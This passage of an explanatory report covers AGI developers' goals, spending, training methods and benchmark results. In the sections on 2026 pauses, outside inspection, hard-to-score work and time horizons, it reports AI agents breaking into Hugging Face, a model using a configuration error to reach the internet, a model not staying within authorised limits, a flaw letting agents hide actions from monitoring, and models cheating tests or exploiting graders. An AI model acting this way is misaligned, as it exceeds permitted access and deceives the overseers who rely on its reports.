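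Amazon comes closest to simply selling models. It has a unit with AGI in its name and develops a family of models called Nova, but its case to investors rests on renting computers and AI services to other businesses. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026) counts how often companies mention superintelligence when they report their results. He found no mentions from Amazon for the third quarter of 2026, but he also found none from Google, so a company's silence in front of investors is weak evidence about what its researchers want to build.

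### The Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund and has described AGI as its purpose from the beginning. The company releases the weights of its main models, so others can run and modify them. Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a first step and the final goal was artificial superintelligence. ByteDance, which created TikTok, has a research group called Seed that works on general intelligence and supplies the models for the chatbot Doubao.

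These companies have much less money for computing. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though not all of it went into AI.

Fitzgerald collected the table's spending figures for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They are each company's total planned capital spending for 2026, as of October.

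| Firm | Stated goal | Who leads the work | Newest main model or family | Spending or computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AGI, its "guiding ambition" | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Gemini 4 Neon; Carbon for the hardest work | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | Alexandr Wang | Muse Wonder Full; Ember for routine work | $135–145 billion; one data centre of about a gigawatt |
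| OpenAI | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Sam Altman | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol | About $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years, by Altman's count in November 2025 |
| Anthropic | "Advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Dario Amodei | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | To "understand the universe" | Elon Musk | Grok | $88.1 billion in 2026 for all of SpaceX |
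| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Mustafa Suleyman | MAI | $170 billion |
| Amazon | No company-wide AGI goal | Peter DeSantis, since December 2025 | Nova | About $220 billion |
| DeepSeek | To "unravel the mystery of AGI" | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek V series | No published accounts |
| Alibaba | AGI, then artificial superintelligence | Eddie Wu | Qwen | 380 billion yuan over three years from 2025 |
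| ByteDance | New approaches to general intelligence | Wu Yonghui, since 2025 | Seed | No published accounts |

Seven of the ten firms name AGI, general intelligence or superintelligence as an aim. Anthropic and SpaceXAI describe their aims in other words but compete to build the same kind of system. Only Amazon presents its models mainly as products. The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because they include a year's capital spending, six months of operating costs and multi-year commitments.

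### How much of the money goes into general AI?

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on lasting assets, which for these firms increasingly means chips and data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October their combined plans for 2026 came to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion, about twice what it spent in 2025. The companies that have discussed 2027 all expect to spend more again.

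No company publishes the share of its spending that goes into general AI. Google comes closest, reporting that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and network equipment and 35% to data centres, but these figures don't show what the equipment is used for. A company can use the same chips to train a new model and later to answer customers' questions.

Most of the spending probably goes to products. Amazon plans to put most of its spending into Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, whose third-quarter sales rose 39% from a year earlier to $46 billion. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the same period, to $30.7 billion, and the company says demand still exceeds what its data centres can supply, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people. The firms would not need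 all this capacity just to train a few experimental models.

Cloud spending can still support work on general AI, because some of the customers are AI developers. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036. Anthropic may therefore train its next model in a data centre that Amazon paid for, and it would be wrong to count that data centre as only a product expense.

Anthropic has no retail or advertising business, so its accounts show an AI developer's costs separately. In the first half of 2026, its computing and infrastructure costs equalled 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That figure covers both developing models and running them for customers. The newspaper also cites a count by *The New York Times* of agreements worth up to $807 billion over about a decade, though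 some depend on conditions, so the final cost may be lower.

The spending also depends on investors' patience. Google, Meta and Amazon together produced $36.4 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they spent about $45 billion more than they brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. A loss of confidence could therefore slow data centre construction even if the research were going well.

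### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves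 new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, which appeared later, belongs to a different line of models, so it didn't reverse that decision. Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. It is unclear whether that delay has ended. Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown, and according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow its overall pace alone. The pauses with known lengths lasted weeks, which is too short to make much difference to a forecast measured in years.

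### What outsiders can't see

People outside these companies know little about how much computing power went into a particular model. Meta says it trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre of about a gigawatt, but the total compute also depends on how long the training ran and how many of the chips it used. Without this information, outside researchers can't easily tell whether a new model is better because Meta used more compute or because it found a better method.

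Failed training runs are even harder to detect. Google planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but missed that date, and in November Neon replaced the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The training may have gone badly, or Google may have decided that the model was too expensive to run or too close to its replacement. The release schedule fits all of these explanations, but they have different implications for whether progress is getting harder.

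Companies also have models that the public can't use. The OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September was a research model, and outsiders learned of Anthropic's delayed training run from a document written for investors. Public tests may therefore understate what a company's best system can do, and outsiders can't measure by how much.

Outside inspection has begun but is limited. In 2026 two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

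## How do the firms try to make neural networks general?

The leading firms use broadly similar methods. They train a network to predict enormous amounts of text, use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems, and then connect it to software so it can carry out tasks. Most of the network's breadth comes from the text. Some researchers, including LeCun, think these methods leave out something essential and are working on other designs.

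### Pre-training

Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then gives a probability to every token that could come next.

The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

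The firms deliberately train their models on varied text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the mix for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. About 55% came from two collections of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia.

A network trained to predict the next token in many kinds of text can lower its loss by learning spelling and grammar, and then which words tend to occur together. Many of the remaining errors are in places where the next token depends on something harder. It's easier to predict the last line of a worked sum if you can do the sum, and easier to predict the next move in the record of a chess game if you know where the pieces are. The same weights have to serve every kind of text, so a method that helps in many places, such as keeping track of who did what,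 lowers the loss more than a trick that works in one.

Predicting text can produce general skills, but it doesn't guarantee them. A network can also reduce its prediction errors by memorising common passages or learning shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems. And people rarely write down some of what they know, such as how hard to grip an egg.

### The scaling law

Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that the loss falls in a regular way as networks grow. They advised spending most new compute on size: with ten times the compute, a developer should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They summarised the results in a formula, a scaling law:

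L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token at the end of training.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a network of limited size. A and a are constants fitted to the experiments.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and b fitted in the same way.

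The 2022 values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Since a and b are well below 1, each further reduction in loss requires a much larger increase in model size or training data than the last.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations per weight per token, so Chinchilla needed roughly 5.9 × 10^23 operations. A developer with ten times as much compute who split the increase evenly between size and data would multiply each by the square root of ten, about 3.16, giving 221 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens.

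| | Chinchilla, 2022 values | Ten times the compute, 2022 values | Chinchilla, corrected values | Ten times the compute, corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

With the 2022 values, using ten times the compute lowers the loss from about 1.94 to about 1.86. The network's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. That is a small gain, though the extra compute removes almost 30% of the avoidable loss.

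The corrected values come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a published graph. The 2022 formula fitted these points badly. One of the original researchers confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the constants had also made the fit worse.

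The correction changed the formula more than the advice. The old values implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, which didn't match DeepMind's other two methods or the 20 used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues got about 20. Later researchers also found discrepancies of up to 15.2% in DeepMind's reported model sizes, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the main results barely change whichever sizes one uses.

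A direct test also supported the advice. Chinchilla used the same training compute as an older DeepMind model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and was trained on more than four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. Developers now often go well beyond 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run.

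### What the loss leaves out

A firm can use a scaling law to estimate a very large model's loss from a set of small models before paying to train the large one. The loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do, because it is an average over all tokens and a valuable skill may affect only a tiny share of them.

Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 20-step calculation correctly about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Gradual improvement at each step would therefore look like an almost sudden new ability to anyone testing only the final answer.

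*Agentic Large Language Models* lists several results that suggest neural networks do not always improve steadily. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models do worse. Occasionally a network that has only memorised its examples learns the general rule after much more training, which researchers call grokking.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

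A pre-trained model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a hard problem isn't always a correct solution. After pre-training, developers therefore use reinforcement learning to train the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

In a common version, the model writes 16 solutions to the same problem. A program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. If four are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the four correct solutions more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the tokens in the other twelve slightly less likely. If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

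During training, the model can write out reasoning of any length before it answers, and its reward depends on the answer. Reasoning that helps, such as checking a step or trying another approach, becomes more common over time. The trained model then uses more compute on each question, which can improve its answers without a larger network.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes all of these stages for one commercial model. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new method could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Better methods therefore matter as well as bigger data centres.

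During Muse Spark's reinforcement learning, each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same number of percentage points to the share of training problems it solved on the first attempt. The share it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose in the same way, and accuracy also improved on problems that weren't in the training.

Meta also reduced the model's reward when its reasoning was long. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model's solutions at first got longer and better. Once the penalty took effect, it solved the problems with far fewer tokens. Its solutions then lengthened again and improved further. In a separate mode, several copies of the model work on a question in parallel. Meta reports that this mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. All of these results are Meta's own measurements.

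A straight line on such a plot can't continue forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on finding the shape of the curve. They found that an S-shaped formula fitted best:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^k)

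R is the share of problems the model solves after using compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the highest share it can reach, C_half is the compute needed for half of the gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, the model has made 75% of its possible gain at three times C_half and 90% at nine times.

They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, while many other well-known adjustments only changed how fast the model reached it. So a run that levels off may show the limit of its method rather than of reinforcement learning in general.

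Meta's straight line may just be the middle of such a curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to their own training runs. They often could hardly tell which fit better until they extended the training to nearly twice the compute. One run then stayed close to the straight line, while another began to level off.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or mainly makes it use its best existing methods more often. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after training on 48,000 mathematics problems. The trained model usually solved more problems than the original on the first attempt, but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem. This suggests that training suppressed some methods that occasionally worked.

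On one planning task that the original model could rarely do, however, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On a set of 240 questions, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may have been rare rather than new, since 16 attempts is a small sample. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies could produce both the gains and the losses.

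### Work that is hard to score

Mathematics and programming suit this training because answers are easy to check objectively. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main automatic checks: comparing an answer with a known solution, running code against tests, checking each step of a formal proof, looking up a fact or seeing who won a game. A model can still learn to exploit these checks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing what the user asked for.

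According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the standard method fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can tell whether the result is correct. A legal strategy, for example, may take years to succeed or fail, and two good editors can disagree about the same chapter.

Training a model on mathematics sometimes improves its other abilities too, but the effect can differ between models. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A firm therefore has to measure the effect on other tasks for each model.

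The main alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to score each answer. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer names the most likely cause and says when to see a doctor. With rubrics, firms can train a model on almost any task, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, the training depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

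In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the grades. With the weak grader, the scores kept rising while real quality levelled off. By the end, the three checkers unanimously rejected 65% of the newly earned credits in medicine and 75% in science. The weak grader's most common error was giving credit for answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

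With the strong grader, the checkers rejected between 15% and 28% of new credits, and the share didn't grow during training. But when strong judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the model from before training. The trained model covered more points, which is mainly what the rubric rewarded, but it was less accurate and less concise.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues, more optimistically, that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both findings could be right if they involve different kinds of error. A grader's random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas a consistent mistake rewards the same bad behavior every time.

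Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, kept a model's story writing improving for longer by changing the reward during training. Because judging a story is easier than writing one, they used a frozen copy of the original model to compare pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion that counted for half of the reward, so by the time the model being trained had learned to exploit one criterion, the reward depended largely on another. Training against a fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, while this method still produced gains after 1,000. Human readers preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

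The method also raised scores on a test of health conversations by 14.6%. These are real gains on work that no program can grade, but the original model had only 4 billion weights, so it was easy to beat. The experiment doesn't show that the method would improve a leading model's writing, let alone work whose quality becomes clear only months later.

### Agents and their notes

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop with other software. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command.

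Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, in September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, and that Meta designed it to work for longer and take more initiative than an ordinary chatbot.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks run into this limit. The model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) has a window of a million tokens, or very roughly 700,000 English words. An agent that reads documents and screens all day can still fill this window. The model then compacts its history by replacing older text with a summary of the steps that matter for later work.

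The model can also divide work among copies of itself. A main agent makes a plan and gives parts of it to sub-agents, each with its own context window. The sub-agents work in parallel and can refer problems back to the main agent. In one of Meta's demonstrations, an agent watches a seller's video of an item, picks out the useful pictures and uses the seller's browser to list the item on Facebook Marketplace.

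Memory files carry information from one task to the next. An agent writes notes to a file, and the software later puts the relevant ones back into the model's context window.

Such notes partly make up for the lack of continual learning, the ability to learn lasting new skills after training without losing old ones. If a customer rejects an invoice for having the wrong reference number, the agent can record the right format and use it next time. Notes also have some advantages over changing the weights, since a user can read, correct or delete them, and a bad note can't damage the model's other abilities.

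But notes work best for things that people can state briefly. A new employee can read a colleague's handover file in an afternoon and still need a year to learn to judge which customers are likely to cause trouble. An agent begins each task with the same weights, so it's always like the employee who has just read the file. A longer file doesn't solve this, because the model has to work out again how to apply everything in it. The agent may also fail to retrieve the right note, and a summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

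Developers can collect records of what agents did and train the next model on them. This gives the model lasting skills, but only when the firm releases a new version, and the model learns what is useful to customers in general rather than the habits of one office.

### LeCun's alternative: predicting in an abstract space

LeCun thinks a general system needs a world model and can't learn a good one from text. A natural alternative is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video, but much of a video is both unpredictable and unimportant. A network that has to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on the movement of leaves, even though the approaching car is what matters.

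His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the missing part instead. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second, the predictor, uses that to estimate the embedding of a hidden part. In simplified form, training minimises this loss:

Loss = | Pred(Enc(x), m) − Enc′(y) |

Here x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, and m is the hidden part's position. Enc is the encoder, Pred is the predictor, and Enc′ is a second copy of the encoder that produces the target. The vertical bars stand for the total difference between the two lists of numbers. Since the target is an embedding, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

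If the encoder gave every video the same embedding, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, Meta's versions update Enc′ slowly, by setting its weights to a running average of the main encoder's past weights rather than training it directly.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes actions into account. Given a picture of the goal, this version could plan a robot arm's movements by predicting the embeddings that different movements would lead to and choosing the movements that ended closest to the goal. The arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time depending on the object.

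In 2026 LeCun and several colleagues presented LeWorldModel, which prevents collapse in a simpler way. A second term in its loss pushes the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, so they can't all be the same. The model has only about 15 million weights, trains in a few hours on a single graphics card and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks. It did about as well as those models on simple simulated control tasks. These results are good evidence that the training method is stable and needs little compute, but they aren't yet evidence of generality, since neither system can do anything like the range of tasks that a language model can.

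### DeepMind's generated worlds

Google DeepMind takes nearly the opposite approach with Genie, a family of models that generate every pixel. A user describes a place in words, and the model produces a scene they can move through. It generates each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, so opening a door or turning round changes what comes next. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates 24 frames per second and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes.

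Reinforcement learning agents need places to practise by trial and error, and building a simulator by hand takes a long time. A model that can generate any number of simulators could help make agents more general by giving them far more varied experience than a fixed set of games. DeepMind has tested this with SIMA 2, an agent built on Gemini that follows instructions in video games. SIMA 2 could also find its way around worlds that Genie 3 had just created, and it improved at new games by practising on tasks that Gemini generated and scored.

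The most practical use so far came in February 2026, when Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, presented a simulator based on Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser sensor readings, and Waymo can use it to create events its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

Errors in a generated world carry over to the agents trained in it. If objects slide too easily, an agent will learn to push them in a way that fails in a real kitchen. Errors also build up because each frame depends on the ones before it, which is one reason the scenes last minutes rather than days. Genie doesn't judge whether the agent did the task well, so that requires a separate system, which in SIMA 2's case was another language model.

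### Changing the weights after training

Continual learning is hard because a network stores different skills in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can make the network worse at an old one. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Cheng and colleagues saw it when they trained Gemma to imitate written solutions to mathematics problems. Gemma got worse on every kind of task they tested outside mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen model forgot less after the same training, probably because a larger Qwen model had written the solutions, which were therefore closer to what the smaller one would have written itself.

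Reinforcement learning may help, because it usually causes less forgetting than imitation. In 2026, Howard Chen and colleagues identified a major reason, which is that the model trains on its own answers. Making some of those answers more likely takes only small changes to the model, whereas copying somebody else's style can take large ones. But Cheng and colleagues still found forgetting after reinforcement learning, so it only reduces the problem.

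*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, applies the idea to learning from demonstrations. The researchers use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and a worked example, while the student gets only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's until the model no longer needs the example. A single model trained this way learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

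That is one of the most encouraging results of 2026, though a person learns far more in a year at work than a few laboratory skills. The method also needs good demonstrations, which an agent working alone may not have.

Researchers at Google are changing the network itself so that different parts update at different speeds, an approach from November 2025 called Nested Learning. The fast parts can store new information while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, did better than standard designs of similar size at predicting text and finding information in long documents, but it was much smaller than a commercial model.

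A firm that solved the technical problem would still have to decide whose experience should change the weights. Today one set of weights can serve millions of customers, and the firm can test it before release. If every customer's copy learned on the job, the firm would have to store each copy's changes separately, keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers, and find a way to check models that had changed since testing.

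## How close do present systems come to human performance?

The best models now match or outperform most people on tests of separate questions with checkable answers, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They are less dependable on long jobs with vague instructions, and they keep little of what they learn along the way. Robots are still much worse than people at ordinary housework.

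### Puzzles and games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests around problems that most people can solve but that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. In ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the puzzles on about 400 people and kept those that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The average participant got about 60% right. Language models scored in the low single digits at first, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026.

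ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and how to win. People can solve all the games. A system scores lower if it needs more moves than people do, so trying everything at random earns very little. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls how much of the game so far the model can see. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and the higher one from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A player learns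 these games by remembering what earlier moves did, so good record-keeping can make a large difference.

The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing Astra with Claude, while the 99.9% score is closer to what OpenAI's whole system can do on these games. In both cases, the model learned unfamiliar rules without any change to its weights, though the games are short and have a definite end. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

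### Exam questions and paid projects

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, most of them from academics. One involves translating a Roman-era inscription, and another is about a small bone in hummingbirds. The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of 2024 got wrong, so early scores were below 10%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview when it could use tools such as web search. There is no ordinary human score to compare this with, because nobody is an expert in all the subjects.

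OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Its 369 tasks include editing a spreadsheet and changing a browser's settings. Computer science students completed about 72% of them, compared with 12% for the best model in 2024. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. However, most of these tasks take a person only a few minutes, and the instructions state exactly what to do.

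The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on work closer to a real job. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had finished for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Judges compare the AI system's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failed attempts had unusable files, missing parts or amateurish work.

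That result is more than a year old and present models are much stronger, so it is weak evidence of what they can do now. But the leading models in 2025 already did well on difficult exams, and that wasn't enough to make them competent freelancers.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, measures models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

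METR first times people with the relevant skills on tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The tasks range from a few seconds to more than eight hours, and METR estimates the human time for many of the longest. Each model then tries the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. P falls from 100% to 0% along an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

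If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and k is 1, its chance of success is 80% on a three-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task. The hours are a person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
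| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later METR changed a modelling assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. Even so, the horizon grew roughly 80-fold or more between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

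METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Mythos Preview succeeded on so many tasks that this length is at or beyond that of the longest ones, where small changes in the results or the fitting method can change the estimate substantially.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. In June 2026 METR found that the model had sometimes cheated by exploiting a test instead of doing the work. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure. Without that penalty, it was over 270 hours, because the model then had too few failures on long tasks to limit the estimate. METR considered neither figure robust.

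The horizon is also much shorter at higher reliability. When METR first tested Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Even 80% reliability is low for most jobs, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil a project with many parts.

A low success rate matters less when answers are easy to check, since the user can run the model many times and keep the attempt that worked. Mathematics suits this approach better than almost any other field.

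### From test problems to unsolved ones

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, and some could take a specialist weeks to solve. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

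There is no human score for the full set of these problems. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and other experts four and a half hours to solve 23 of them, mostly from the easier tiers. The average team solved 19%, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The teams would have done better with more time, but few people could have solved problems from so many different fields.

Problems without a known solution are a harder test because the answer can't be in the training data. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model found the disproof during an evaluation. Ten more results followed in August. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000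 on each, but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether these equations can "blow up", with the speed of the fluid becoming infinite. OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents, which found a case where they do, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The work took 88 hours, plus 17 to write the proof as checkable code and verify it, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

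The result covers a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published similar results for several related equations. The mathematician Terence Tao called theirs "a remarkable achievement". Tao (2026) also noted that they had extended an approach by two other mathematicians and that their arguments contained significant AI input. Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied. The dispute affects how much credit the model deserves, because finishing a promising human approach is easier than finding one.

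### The 722 manuscripts

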